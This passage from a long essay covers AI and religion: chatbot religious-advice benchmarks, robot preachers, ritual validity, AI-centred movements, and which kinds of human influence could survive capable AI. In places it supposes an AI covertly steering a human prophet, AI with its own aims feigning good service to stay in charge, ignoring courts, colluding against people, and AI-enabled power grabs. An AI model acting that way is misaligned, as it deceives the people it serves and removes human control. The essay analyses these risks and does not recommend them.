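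Kadous and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found that the models gave advice like a secular therapist's, treating the user's own choice as the highest good, guilt as a symptom to relieve, and vows as open to renegotiation. In one case, a new employee had a weekly meeting that clashed with Friday prayers, which Sunni men have a duty to attend together. Inkling explained the duty correctly, but within the same paragraph it treated the duty as optional: "Only you can decide if deferring Jumu'ah for this season is acceptable".

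Naming the faith roughly doubled the share of correct first answers, but models then at least partly abandoned about one in six of those answers under pressure. In one conversation, a practising Catholic had to decide whether to agree to an assisted death for their father, who had pancreatic cancer. GPT-5.6 Terra explained why the Church couldn't approve, recommended palliative care and suggested calling a priest. When the user asked it to set faith aside, it replied that in secular ethics the father's own choice would carry great weight, and its score fell from +1 to −1.

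I'm not sure this last answer was a failure. The user had asked for a secular view, and many believers would want an adviser who could give one. The test measures how closely advice follows a tradition's texts, not how well it serves the person asking. The scores also depend on AI judges, one of which was among the models tested, and no human graded the full set of conversations. But a quirk of the judges can't easily explain why one line about the user's faith changed the advice so much, because they didn't know whether a model had received that line.

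### Advice on openly Christian questions

Chatbots seem to do better when the question is obviously religious. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) tested 14 models on 120 Christian scenarios, covering subjects from the Trinity to church discipline and abuse, and collected 8,792 scored answers. The models averaged 87.2 out of 100 without special instructions. When they were told to reason openly, cite only what they could support and refer people to human help when necessary, the average rose to 91.1 and every model improved.

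The largest gain was in recognising when someone needed a pastor, a doctor, a lawyer or the police, as with a user who was afraid at home and had been told that the Bible required wives to submit. Referral scores rose from 85.9 to 96.7 in scenarios where a referral mattered. Also asking models to compare Christian perspectives lowered the overall average to 89.0. Comparison helped with disputes such as infant baptism but was a distraction for people in danger.

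The scores are probably too generous. Chao had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers from different churches, including a Southern Baptist and a Roman Catholic. They gave lower marks than the AI judges in 92% of cases, by about nine points on average. These reviewers were also AI, so we still don't know what marks real clergy would give.

Chao's scores and those from *FaithfulBench* use different scales, but one set probably looks so much better because its questions make clear which religion they concern. A model can infer this from a question about the Trinity more easily than from one about a Friday meeting. Chatbots may therefore depart furthest from a believer's tradition when the believer doesn't think of the question as religious.

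Even the scheme Chao used to sort the questions comes from Protestant teaching. It puts baptism and ordination among the secondary doctrines, on which faithful Christians may differ, but Catholics and Orthodox Christians see the sacraments as part of what the Church is. Chao acknowledges this and adjusts the scoring for questions from those traditions, but any supplier that writes one set of instructions for all Christians will face the same problem.

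### How one default could change many faiths

An AI assistant can change what religious communities believe without converting anyone, if it gives members of different faiths the same sort of advice and some of them accept it without checking it.

Let *x* be the share of a community that considers some duty binding, such as keeping a vow. A share *m* of its members defer to an AI assistant on the matter, and its usual advice leaves a share *d* of those people thinking the duty is binding. The new share is:

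(1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *d*

Suppose 90% of a strict community and 30% of a lenient one consider the duty binding, a fifth of each defer to the assistant, and *d* is 40%. The strict community falls to 80% and the lenient one rises to 32%, so the gap shrinks from 60 points to 48. Because *d* is the same for both communities, it cancels out of the difference, and the gap shrinks by a fifth whatever the assistant advises. If the same thing happened in each of three generations, the gap would shrink to about 31 points without anyone changing religion.

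This is only arithmetic, and nobody has measured such a shift. It assumes that both communities use assistants with the same default and that nothing else offsets its effect. If one community mostly used Grok and the other mostly used Claude, they might diverge instead. Therapists and advice columnists have also given secular advice to believers for decades, so AI might speed up a change already under way.

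Whether official doctrine would follow a shift in members' views depends on who decides it. The Catholic Church reaffirmed its ban on artificial contraception in 1968 and has kept it ever since, although most American Catholics don't think contraception is wrong. A church whose members choose their own minister could change much sooner, because they would probably choose someone who agreed with them.

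### Tools built for one faith

Believers can avoid a general default by choosing a chatbot built for their own tradition. *FaithfulBench* suggests that such tools could work well, since models improved when given a guide, and the three best then conceded almost nothing under pressure. Ordinary assistants may also improve for people who don't switch, because stored conversations may already show that a user is Muslim. These tests gave the models no such history.

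But someone has to write the guide, and that person gains influence over everyone who uses it. Kadous and colleagues saw this when they first tried to cover six families of Protestant churches with a single guide. Average scores ranged from 0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas to 0.32 on Methodist ones, so the test mostly measured how closely the guide resembled each church.

They then asked 50 everyday questions from the standpoint of seven Protestant traditions. The advice was the same on 78% of the questions and differed in substance on 16%. The final test used only questions on which the advice was the same. A commercial Protestant chatbot couldn't leave out the disputed questions so easily. It would have to pick a side, send people to their own church or give vague answers, and any of these could gradually change what its users think Protestants believe.

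People also have to open the right tool. The employee with the Friday meeting wanted help with his schedule, and he would probably have asked whatever assistant he used at work.

### What religious authorities allow

Clergy can also tell believers which tools to use, and several authorities, especially the Vatican, have started to set limits. In a January 2026 message, Pope Leo XIV warned against treating AI as an all-knowing friend and an "oracle" of all advice, according to *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026), from the US bishops' conference (USCCB). The Express Tribune (2026) reports that in February he told priests in Rome not to have AI write their sermons and cautioned against relying on technology for spiritual guidance.

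In May the Pope approved a commission on AI drawn from several Vatican departments, announced in the Vatican's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026). Later that month he issued an encyclical, one of the weightiest forms of papal teaching. According to Axios, it warns that AI could erode human judgement, deepen inequality and make war easier.

Local rules are more specific. The Pillar's *How are dioceses handling AI policies* describes one diocese that lets staff use AI to make teaching materials and even chatbots, but not to replace people in pastoral care or spiritual direction, or to "make moral, ethical, or theological decisions". The last restriction may be hard to apply. If a divorced man asks a diocesan chatbot whether he may take communion, a useful answer comes close to being such a decision.

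Muslim authorities have generally accepted AI as an assistant to scholars. In 2019, Dubai's religious affairs department launched an automated fatwa service that answered common questions about prayer. Egypt's official fatwa body, Dar al-Ifta, held an international conference in August 2025 on training muftis for the age of AI, and maintains that AI can help a mufti but can't replace one. One reason is that a fatwa should take account of the questioner's circumstances, which a good mufti asks about. A chatbot can ask too, so this argument will weaken if chatbots become better at it. Another reason is that someone trustworthy must answer for the ruling, and improvements in chatbots' questioning won't weaken that requirement.

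In 2019, the law committee of Conservative Judaism in America adopted a ruling on AI by Rabbi Daniel Nevins that holds people responsible for what machines do. Orthodox Jews have no single authority that could approve or ban a chatbot for all of them. Each community can follow its own rabbi, much as Jews already choose between rival agencies that certify food as kosher.

Believers can enforce limits as well. Zheng and colleagues report that an AI "priest" on the website Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of its launch in 2024, after a public backlash. That worked because everyone could see the character and its collar, but no bishop can see what Catholics ask an AI privately on their phones.

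Certification is also difficult because AI changes much faster than a kosher recipe. A rabbi or bishop might spend months checking a chatbot's answers, and the supplier might replace the underlying model a few weeks later.

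## Preaching, ritual and new religions

A believer loses nothing by ignoring a chatbot's advice. But a preacher may ask her for a tenth of her income, her Sunday mornings and a say in whom she marries, so she has good reason to consider more than how well he speaks.

### Why believers watch what preachers do

In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that people judge a belief partly by what its teachers give up for it. Language makes it easy to spread a belief you don't hold. Someone who tells you that blue mushrooms are safe may be lying, but if he eats one himself, he probably isn't. Henrich called such acts credibility-enhancing displays, meaning acts that a teacher would be unlikely to perform if he didn't believe what he taught. He argued that people evolved to give weight to these displays as a protection against liars. They matter especially in religion, because people can't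 test claims about a god as directly as they can test whether a mushroom is safe. A preacher who fasts, stays celibate or gives away his property shows that he believes what he preaches.

Suppose that half of all preachers are sincere, and that 80% of the sincere ones would live in poverty for their faith but only 10% of the frauds would. Out of 200 preachers, 80 sincere ones and 10 frauds would live in poverty. A listener who meets a poor preacher can be 89% sure that he is sincere, up from 50%. A fine sermon is much weaker evidence of sincerity, because frauds can preach well too.

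Fasting and celibacy are no hardship for an AI, so they are not evidence that it believes anything. An AI might one day give away money it had earned, or refuse to deny its faith when its supplier threatened to delete it, but that would impress people only if they thought the AI minded losing the money or being deleted.

Henrich's theory doesn't rule out a religion based on AI, because human followers could make the sacrifices. The Bible can't make sacrifices either, but people have died for what it teaches.

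Surveys support the theory, finding that adults who grew up around people who acted on their religion are more likely to be religious themselves. But Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* that children in devout homes also face more pressure to believe, which could also explain the finding. Robots offered a better test because a temple can change its preacher without changing anyone's upbringing.

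### Robot preachers in Kyoto and Singapore

Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, introduced a robot preacher called Mindar in 2019. It looks like the Buddhist deity of mercy and gives the same 25-minute sermon every time. Human preachers give their own sermons in the building next door. Researchers surveyed 422 people as they left one building or the other, and excluded 24 who had come specially to see Mindar. Everyone received 1,000 yen, about $8, and could donate any of it to the temple.

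Eighty percent of the human preachers' listeners gave something, compared with 68% of Mindar's. But visitors had not been assigned to a building at random, and 39% of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62% of the human preachers' audience. The gap in donations remained when the team allowed for people's beliefs and earlier donations, though differences between the sermons could still explain some of it.

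Visitors rated human preachers only slightly more credible than the robot Mindar, at 3.51 against 3.12 out of 5. The robot did clearly worse at attracting donations among people who found human preachers highly credible, but the choice of preacher made hardly any difference among those who found them less credible. If the same is true elsewhere, a church whose clergy had lost people's trust in a scandal would risk less by using a machine.

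In a Taoist temple in Singapore, a robot and a human gave the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching* on different, randomly chosen days. The 239 participants donated less money after hearing the robot. They were also less willing to hand out flyers for the temple or pass on the sermon's message, though the last effect was barely detectable. They rated the temple 0.8 points less credible on a five-point scale, so using a robot may damage a temple's reputation.

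This was a better test than the one in Kyoto, but it was weaker than one would expect from a study of 239 people. The study lasted two weeks, so it had at most 14 days to assign, but the analysis treated every visitor as independent. A couple of unusual days could have affected the result.

For the last study, 274 American Christians read a sermon online. The researchers told some of them that a preacher had written it and others that an AI had. In fact Jackson had written it himself, so only the label differed. Participants then rated the supposed author, and how committed they would feel if they heard the sermon in their own church:

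| Average rating out of 10 | Label said AI | Label said preacher |
|---|---|---|
| Author's capacity to think and feel | 3.3 | 8.6 |
| Author's credibility | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Author's likability | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Reader's expected religious commitment | 5.4 | 6.4 |

The label lowered the author's credibility by about three points but expected commitment by only one. People presumably have other reasons to stay loyal to their church, such as friends there.

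These studies only partly support Henrich's theory. Jackson and colleagues measured credibility with questions such as whether the preacher believes the sermon's message, and a machine scores low on that question almost by definition. Readers also found the supposed AI author less likable, and this seemed to matter separately. None of the studies varied what a preacher had sacrificed. A stricter test would compare a human preacher who lives in comfort with one who has given up a career, and check whether the robot does worse than both.

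The studies are also partly out of date because they predate ChatGPT. Mindar could not answer a question or remember a visitor. NUS's *Why Robot Monks Cannot Replace Human Faith* mentions a newer robot, Kyoto University's Buddharoid, that can deliver Buddhist teachings, but nobody seems to have repeated the temple experiments with a current AI model. A preacher that talks with each listener might seem more like it has a mind, which would make it more credible. But in the original studies, even the people most inclined to see robots as humanlike found them less credible than humans.

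Jackson and other colleagues combined five studies in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*. They found that religion had declined fastest in countries and regions with many robots, even after allowing for other differences in technology and wealth. People who entered occupations with more exposure to AI also became less likely to believe in God. Most of this evidence is correlational, and places that adopt robots early may differ in ways that are hard to measure. But if automation does cause religious decline, AI may weaken religion rather than take it over. That would be a problem for the Japanese temples that are trying AI monks because they are losing members, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Tempel in Japan kämpften mit KI-Mönchen gegen sinkende Mitgliederzahlen*.

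### Sermons with a hidden author

In the online study, believing that an AI had written the sermon was enough to put readers off. A preacher who reads out an AI's words without saying so avoids that problem.

Around the start of 2023, Rabbi Joshua Franklin read out a sermon that ChatGPT had written at a synagogue in the Hamptons, near New York. His congregation took it for the work of a renowned British rabbi. He said afterwards that he had expected truck drivers to lose their jobs to AI long before rabbis did, according to Fortune (2023). But he also thought that ChatGPT lacked compassion and couldn't build a community.

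*God says we are right!* (2026) describes a more systematic study that found the same split between what people say about AI and how they judge its work. Muslim participants said they distrusted AI for religious guidance and preferred answers from scholars, but they preferred the AI's answers when they didn't know who had written them. The AI's answers had serious faults that participants often missed, so this preference doesn't show that AI is a better guide.

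Some believers may not mind hearing from a machine, even when they know it is one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people who think moral truths are objective may care less about who conveys them. For these people, a good answer about forgiveness would be just as good from a machine as from a priest. But the surveys mainly supported other explanations for why religious people ask AI for advice, and asking for advice is a smaller step than accepting a machine as a preacher.

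In June 2023, about 300 people attended a service in Fürth, Germany, that was openly led by AI. AI produced the sermon, prayers, blessings and music, and avatars on a screen led the 37-minute service, according to Steenhuisen (2025) in *Digital avatars and experimental generative AI*. This Is Tucson reported that an avatar sometimes drew unintended laughter, and The Conversation reported that one person told reporters there was "no heart and no soul". But Simmerlein, the theologian who created the service, found in *Sacred Meets Synthetic* that attendees' opinions varied widely. There was no comparable service with a human leader, so the criticism could be about the stiff avatars of 2023 as much as about AI.

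AI will probably reach congregations more through human preachers than through screens. In a 2024 survey of senior Protestant clergy in the US, reported in Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025), only 12% were comfortable using AI to write sermons, but 43% saw its merits for preparing them. A pastor who sits with the dying and lives on a small salary has credibility that an AI lacks. If she reads out a sermon written by AI, the congregation may trust it because they trust her. She can still cut anything she disagrees with, if she has time to read it carefully before Sunday.

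### What ritual office requires

Some religious acts count only if the right person performs them. South Korea's largest Buddhist order appeared to relax this rule on 6 May 2026, when it held a ceremony at its main temple in Seoul for a robot it named Gabi. Buddhistdoor Global's *Humanoid Robot “Gabi” Takes Precept Vows at Buddhist Temple in South Korea* reports that the order accepted Gabi as a lay follower, and that it was to serve as an "honorary" monk for a few weeks of festivities. Headlines nonetheless called Gabi a monk. IBTimes UK's *Humanoid Robot Gabi Becomes South Korea's First 'Honourary Monk'* reports that the robot ran on remote control and prerecorded audio.

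The order rewrote the five Buddhist precepts for Gabi, with help from Gemini and ChatGPT. Gabi promised to respect life, not to damage other robots or objects, to obey humans without talking back, not to deceive, and to save energy by not overcharging. The vow of obedience would make Gabi a poor leader. A human who takes the precepts receives a symbolic incense burn on the forearm, but Gabi got a festival sticker. The burn is a small credibility-enhancing display, and a robot can imitate little of it.

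In the early Buddhist monastic code, monks ask each candidate for full ordination whether he is a human being. The traditional explanation is that a serpent once took human form and became a monk, but the others discovered him when they saw his real shape while he slept. An AI that answered the question truthfully would fail, however well it knew the scriptures. The code also requires a quorum of validly ordained monks, which links each new monk to a line of earlier ones. Other schools have their own rules, but these don't necessarily test skill either. News On Japan's *Ordination Ceremony Held at Kyoto's Higashi Honganji* describes a ceremony in August 2026 at which children could enter the priesthood from the age of nine.

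In the Catholic Church, only a validly ordained priest can consecrate the Eucharist or absolve sins in confession, and only a baptised man can be ordained. In the fourth century, a North African movement called the Donatists held that clergy who had betrayed the faith under persecution could no longer give valid sacraments. The Church rejected this, so a Mass is valid even if the priest is corrupt and says it badly. A Mass said by an AI would be invalid even if the AI performed the rite perfectly. The AI "priest" on Catholic.com had no authority to absolve sins, but Steenhuisen notes that it listened to confessions and absolved people before it lost its title.

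Baptism is a harder case because the Catholic Church allows anyone to baptise in an emergency, even a non-Christian, provided they intend to do what the Church does. A hospital robot could pour the water and say the words, but Catholics would have to decide whether it counts as "anyone" and whether it can intend anything.

Some Jewish prayers, including the mourner's Kaddish, require a quorum of ten adult Jews, regardless of how learned they are. Orthodox communities count only men. Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, who died in 1718, considered whether a golem, an artificial man made by mystical means, could be the tenth, and concluded that it could not. In the Talmud, Rabbi Zeira returns such a creature to dust when it fails to answer him, and Ashkenazi reasoned that Zeira would not have destroyed something that could complete a quorum. An AI could have answered Zeira, so a modern rabbi might need a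 different argument for excluding one, but the ability to talk would not make an AI Jewish, as the quorum requires.

Religions can change such rules. Conservative Judaism in America allowed its congregations to count women in the quorum in 1973, and the Church of England ordained its first women priests in 1994. In both cases, women were already members of the community and many of them wanted the change. An AI would need human members to campaign for it, and they would first have to persuade others that it could belong. A small independent church could ordain an AI now, but that would not make Catholics or Orthodox Jews more likely to accept rituals the AI performed.

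Religions have long used machines in ritual without giving them religious authority. Tibetan Buddhists, for example, use prayer wheels, some of which are driven by water or wind. An AI could similarly read out prayers or guide a worshipper through a rite while humans decided what made the rite valid.

### New movements and their followers

A new religion centred on AI could avoid these rules. Several apparent examples have received far more attention than their membership justifies.

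Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded Way of the Future to promote the worship of a godhead based on AI. It became famous in 2017, but it held no regular services, and he closed it at the end of 2020. When he announced its revival in 2023, he told Bloomberg that a couple of thousand people wanted to take part. This was his own estimate of interest, and attendance could be much lower.

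The beliefs about a "spiral" that appeared in 2025 had no founder. After long conversations with chatbots, especially OpenAI's GPT-4o, some people became convinced that they had awakened a conscious being. Its messages were often about spirals, recursion and awakening. These users in effect became its missionaries. Adele Lopez, who collected many cases, described how they published its manifestos and shared prompts meant to make other chatbots take on the same character.

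Some of the mystical content probably came from the models' tendencies. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that when two copies of Claude talked freely to each other, their conversations usually drifted towards gratitude and cosmic unity. The human devotion was often real, and it sometimes damaged marriages and mental health. But nobody has a reliable count of believers, and chatbots wrote many of the posts. The believers shared a vocabulary but had no agreed doctrine or regular meetings. They also depended on companies that could withdraw the models, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

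In January 2026 a social network called Moltbook opened for AI agents. Within days, agents had posted scriptures for the Church of Molt, also known as Crustafarianism, which had 64 prophets and taught that memory is sacred. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security firm Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned them and that humans could pose as agents. The scriptures show that AI systems can quickly produce something that looks like a religion, but not that any AI believed it. Hardly any humans seem to have adopted it.

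More recently, in October 2026, a virtual temple called Sansa drew a million people in a week, according to Hà Thu (2026), in *Chàng trai 26 tuổi đứng sau cơn sốt 'chùa online'*. An unemployed 26-year-old Korean with no programming experience built it with AI, finishing the first version in half an hour. Walla, an Israeli news site, asked in a headline whether this was AI's new religion and wrote that a million people had already joined, though they had only visited a website with simple graphics and almost nothing to do. Its creator had wanted some quiet, and presumably many of the visitors did too.

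### How religions grow

None of these movements has become a large religion, but all are very young, and successful religions can stay small for a long time. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that Christianity grew from 1,000 people in the year 40 to about 34 million in 350, which requires growth of only 40% per decade. At that rate, there would have been only about 7,500 Christians in the year 100, when few Romans had reason to notice them.

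A religion can grow through births or converts. Let *b* be the number of children that members raise per member, *r* the share of those children who stay, and *c* the number of lasting converts per member in a generation. Each generation is then this many times as large as the last:

*b* × *r* + *c*

If couples have two children, *b* is 1. If 60% of the children stay, the religion needs two converts for every five members to stay the same size. If couples have four children and 80% stay, it grows by 60% per generation without any converts.

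The Amish are close to this second case. They accept few converts and avoid much modern technology, yet their numbers double about every 20 years. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful now. Birth rates also affected larger churches. Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde found in 2001 that differences in childbearing explained about three-quarters of the shift from mainline to conservative Protestant churches among Americans born between 1903 and 1973. An AI that won every theological argument would not have changed that part of the shift.

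Converts are hard to win, and they usually join through people they know. In the 1960s John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied an early American group of the Unification Church and found that most people who joined had first become close to members. In 1980 Stark and William Bainbridge reported figures from Mormon missionaries. About one in 1,000 visits to strangers led to a conversion, compared with half of first meetings at the home of a Mormon friend or relative. The comparison exaggerates the effect of friendship, because people who accept such an invitation are often interested already, but the gap is 500-fold, so friendship could still matter a great deal.

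Even intense persuasion has had limited success. Eileen Barker studied about 1,000 people who attended Unification Church workshops near London in 1979, when many newspapers accused the church of brainwashing. About nine in ten didn't join, and most of those who did had left within two years.

An AI could make up for a low conversion rate by reaching many people. If an assistant recommended a new faith to 100 million users and converted one in 1,000, as Mormon missionaries did with strangers, it would gain 100,000 converts. If 60% of them left within two years, 40,000 would remain, more than most new religions ever have. But the missionaries had congregations ready to welcome newcomers. An assistant that preached to so many people would also soon attract the attention of its supplier and existing churches.

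### A god that answers every prayer

An AI might also replace the friends who usually bring people into a religion. It can listen at any hour, remember a worshipper's troubles and answer every prayer in words. Participants in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) liked having a private prayer assistant outside their social circle. But one worried that debating with the system might place it "between the user and God", and another feared "cult-like influences" on the direction of a person's prayers. If a lonely person comes to trust an AI more than anyone else, it may be able to lead them to a new faith.

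An AI that answers prayers risks being proved wrong, because people can check some of its answers. If a mother asks whether her son will survive his operation and the AI says yes, she will know within days whether it was right. Most established religions rarely promise anything so specific. The AI could give vaguer answers, but then it would lose some of its advantage over a silent god.

A religion that people practise alone on their phones also gives them no one to marry and no one to bring them food when they are ill. They don't see other members making sacrifices, which on Henrich's theory is much of what would convince them and their children. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1994 that strict churches are strong partly because their demands drive away people who would take the benefits and contribute little. A god that comforts everyone and asks for nothing would attract those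 people.

An AI could deal with most of these problems by bringing its users together. It could introduce believers who live near each other, and ask them to meet every week and to give a tenth of their income to members in need. Much of the conversion would then happen through friendships between humans, and members would make the visible sacrifices that show commitment.

An AI could also find a human prophet for a new religion by backing many preachers and dropping the ones who failed. The prophet would fast and give away his house, while the AI wrote his sermons and told him which members to visit. His followers might never know how much of their religion came from the AI.

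## Which forms of human influence could survive, and whose

A prophet whose sermons come from an AI still has followers who obey him, but he has influence of his own only if he could preach something else and keep his followers. The same applies to a president who signs whatever an AI drafts and a voter who copies an AI's choices onto her ballot.

People might keep influence over politics and religion in six ways. They could hold the legal right to make or veto decisions, set the aims that AI pursues for them, or own and configure the AI systems. They could also fill roles that people want humans to have, consult rival AI advisers, or act as an AI's spokesman.

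The table shows where people would keep real authority, and where only formal authority, for each of these in three cases. AI might be obedient and in many hands, with many groups controlling systems of similar ability. It might be obedient but in few hands, with a few firms, states or people controlling the best systems. Or it might pursue aims that nobody gave it.

| Form of influence | Obedient AI, many hands | Obedient AI, few hands | AI with its own aims |
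|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right to decide or veto | Real where people can check and make counter-proposals | Formal for everyone but the few | Formal |
| Setting aims for AI delegates | Real | Real for the few, formal for others | Formal |
| Owning and configuring AI | Real, but competition limits it | Real, and stronger than any other form | Formal |
| Roles people want a human to fill | Real within the role | Real within the role, if the few allow it | Real within the role, if the AI allows it |
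| Rival AI advisers | Real | Formal | Formal, unless the systems' aims conflict |
| Speaking for an AI | Mostly formal | Formal, unless nobody can check the spokesman | Formal |

Many groups use AI today, but a handful of companies configure the best systems, so the present lies somewhere between the two obedient cases.

### The right to decide or veto

A parliament can reject a budget that an AI wrote, and a church assembly can reject a new prayer book. Such vetoes can be strong. In 2012 the Church of England's bishops and clergy voted to allow women bishops, but the lay members of its General Synod fell six votes short of the required two-thirds, which delayed the change until 2014.

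A veto gives people less influence when the status quo is bad for them. In 1978 the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled a vote in which one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept it or keep things as they are. Suppose a parliament wants to spend £50 billion on defence and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. Current spending is £20 billion, and the defence ministry's AI proposes the new budget, trying to get as much as possible. Parliament prefers anything between £20 billion and £80 billion to the status quo, so the AI can get almost £80 billion. If current spending were £45 billion, it could get only about £55 billion.

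The proposer therefore gains most in a crisis, when doing nothing is worst. Parliament could avoid this by writing its own £50 billion proposal, but it would need people, or another AI, able to work out what to spend the money on.

Sam Altman has described an extreme version of this problem, in which AI models "kind of accidentally take over" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). An American president would keep every legal power, but the AI would be so capable that the president couldn't do better than follow it.

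A veto also needs people who will carry it out. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, opened its blog with James Madison's doubt that written limits, or "parchment barriers", would be enough to restrain power (Ball 2026, in *Introducing Intelligence Age*). If a few people control the AI that runs the police and the treasury, they can ignore a court ruling against them. If the AI controls itself, it can ignore the ruling too.

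### Setting aims for AI delegates

A city council could tell an AI to shorten bus journeys without raising fares. A mosque committee could tell one to distribute its charity fund, putting widows' needs ahead of building repairs. Both groups need an AI that does what they meant and results they can see, such as bus times and whether widows have received their money. They don't have to follow every step the AI takes.

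The influence people have by setting an AI's aims disappears if the AI changes what they want. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots that framed issues around particular values shifted people's attitudes on contested policies without saying they were trying to persuade. According to the paper, users may absorb a model's arguments and mistake them for a clearer version of their own views. If a councillor asks an AI what a good bus network should aim for, likes the answer and then orders the AI to pursue it, the AI has chosen the aim even though she formally set it.

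If a few suppliers control the best AI, their instructions override a local council's wherever the two conflict. An AI with its own aims might run the council's buses well for years to stay in charge, so the council would learn little about those aims from the good results.

### Owning and configuring the systems

Whoever trains a model, writes its standing instructions and can switch it off influences everything its users do with it. The owner of a popular chatbot, for example, can decide how it describes a tax plan. A religious denomination can build its own chatbot, but if it uses a company's model, it controls only the chatbot's guide to doctrine, not the model's training.

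This form of influence depends on property law and technical skill, and competition limits it. A supplier that slants its answers may lose customers when there are ten good alternatives, but that risk is much smaller when there are two. A government can also take control of a supplier through regulation, contracts or force, leaving the owner with only formal authority.

Owners could also lose control to their own AI systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026. People can still be in control if they supervise that work. But if an AI with its own aims built its successors and nobody understood the code, the owners would be approving work they couldn't check.

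### Roles people want a human to fill

A more skilful AI doesn't automatically replace people in roles that depend on a preference for humans or on rules about who can perform a ritual. When a town floods, for example, residents want the mayor to come and look, and a dying man may want a chaplain who will also die one day.

Such preferences may weaken in a generation that grew up talking to AI. The roles can also lose their power while people still want humans to fill them. The British monarch must approve every act of Parliament, but none has refused since 1708, and most people who want a king don't want him to set their taxes. Similarly, people who insist on a human mayor because they want her sympathy may not mind if an AI makes all her decisions.

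The remaining form is influence over people one deals with in person. A chaplain may change how family members treat one another for decades without affecting who pays for the hospital. This is the only form that could stay real in all three cases, because whoever holds power might have no reason to interfere with it, though it would last only as long as they left it alone.

### Rival AI advisers

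A tenants' association can have its own AI look for traps in a housing bill that landlords support. A parish that disputes its diocese's reasons for closing a church can have an AI go through the accounts. When both sides of a dispute have AI advisers, neither has to rely on the other's account of the facts.

This works only if the advisers fail in different ways. Suppose each AI misses a hidden flaw in the bill 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, two will both miss it 4% of the time, and five will all miss it 0.03% of the time. If half of each AI's misses instead come from a blind spot they all share, two will both miss it about 11% of the time and five will all miss it about 10% of the time, and adding more advisers cannot lower the rate below 10%.

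Rival AI advisers are likely to share blind spots. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) cites findings that popular chatbots answer the same question in similar ways, and attributes this to shared training data, overlapping training methods and similar designs. Chatbots differ more on openly political matters. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) notes that political leanings vary even between models of the same family, and that one model can lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights. Rival advisers may therefore be better at exposing a slant than at finding what they have all left out.

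If a few people control all the AI advisers, the advisers are not really competing. AI systems with their own aims might expose each other's lies if those aims conflicted, or they might make a deal at people's expense.

### Speaking for an AI

Some people may keep a role as spokesmen for an AI. Koki Okumura, for example, is the nominal head of Japan's AI-led Path to Rebirth party, and a prophet might likewise preach what an AI writes. Such a person has real power only if he can change the AI's message and nobody else can check it.

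Influence over the oracle at Delphi could help bring down a king. According to Herodotus, King Cleomenes of Sparta wanted to remove his fellow king Demaratus, so he had an influential man at Delphi persuade the priestess, who declared that Demaratus was not his father's son. The Spartans could not ask Apollo themselves, and Demaratus lost his throne.

Most people can now ask an AI questions themselves, so a human spokesman for it adds little. That could change if companies kept their best systems private. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, relays an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have questioned whether some internal models can safely be released at all. A government acting on such a model's findings might have only the company's account of them. A spokesman would also be useful to an AI with its own aims, but the AI could replace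 one who changed its message.

### How suppliers gain power when everyone has equal access

Unequal access to AI is one way influence could become concentrated. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an earlier version of the study with the debaters, that campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have a stronger case. Giving everyone the same AI at the same price would solve that problem, but they would all depend on one supplier's choices.

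If two candidates rent the same AI and each uses it to move voters by 3 points, their efforts cancel out. But if the supplier has made the model slightly better at arguing for low taxes, so that it moves voters 3.5 points in that direction, the low-tax candidate gains half a point. Both campaigns paid the same price, and neither can undo the difference by using the model more skilfully.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI traced this to someone changing Grok's instructions on the social network X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Computer scientist Jen Golbeck got an answer about "white genocide" even when she shared a photo from a dog show. She told reporters that it didn't really matter what anyone said to Grok, according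 to Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with ‘white genocide'?* (2025).

xAI said the change was unauthorised and broke its policies. Musk, who was born in South Africa, often posted about the same subject, but that doesn't show he ordered the change. Whoever made it altered the answers of a chatbot with a huge audience by editing a few lines of text. All of Grok's users on X had equal access, and it did nothing to protect them.

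xAI's later changes were deliberate. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the instructions that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July 2025, answers to more than half had moved to the right. A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. A supplier can therefore give one audience a slanted product and another a balanced one.

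But the same test showed the limits of the owner's control. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. Short instructions steer a model imprecisely, and retraining it might give its owner more control at greater cost.

Changing what a chatbot writes is also easier than changing what its users believe. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the covertly persuasive chatbot brought up its subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and the researchers expect a company attempting this to have modest effects. A supplier may have more influence when it refuses to help one side, or when its chatbot advises officials who don't check the answers.

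### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Concentration could also let someone take power without persuading the public. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, start from the fact that nobody has ever seized a country alone. A coup needs soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse to take part. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

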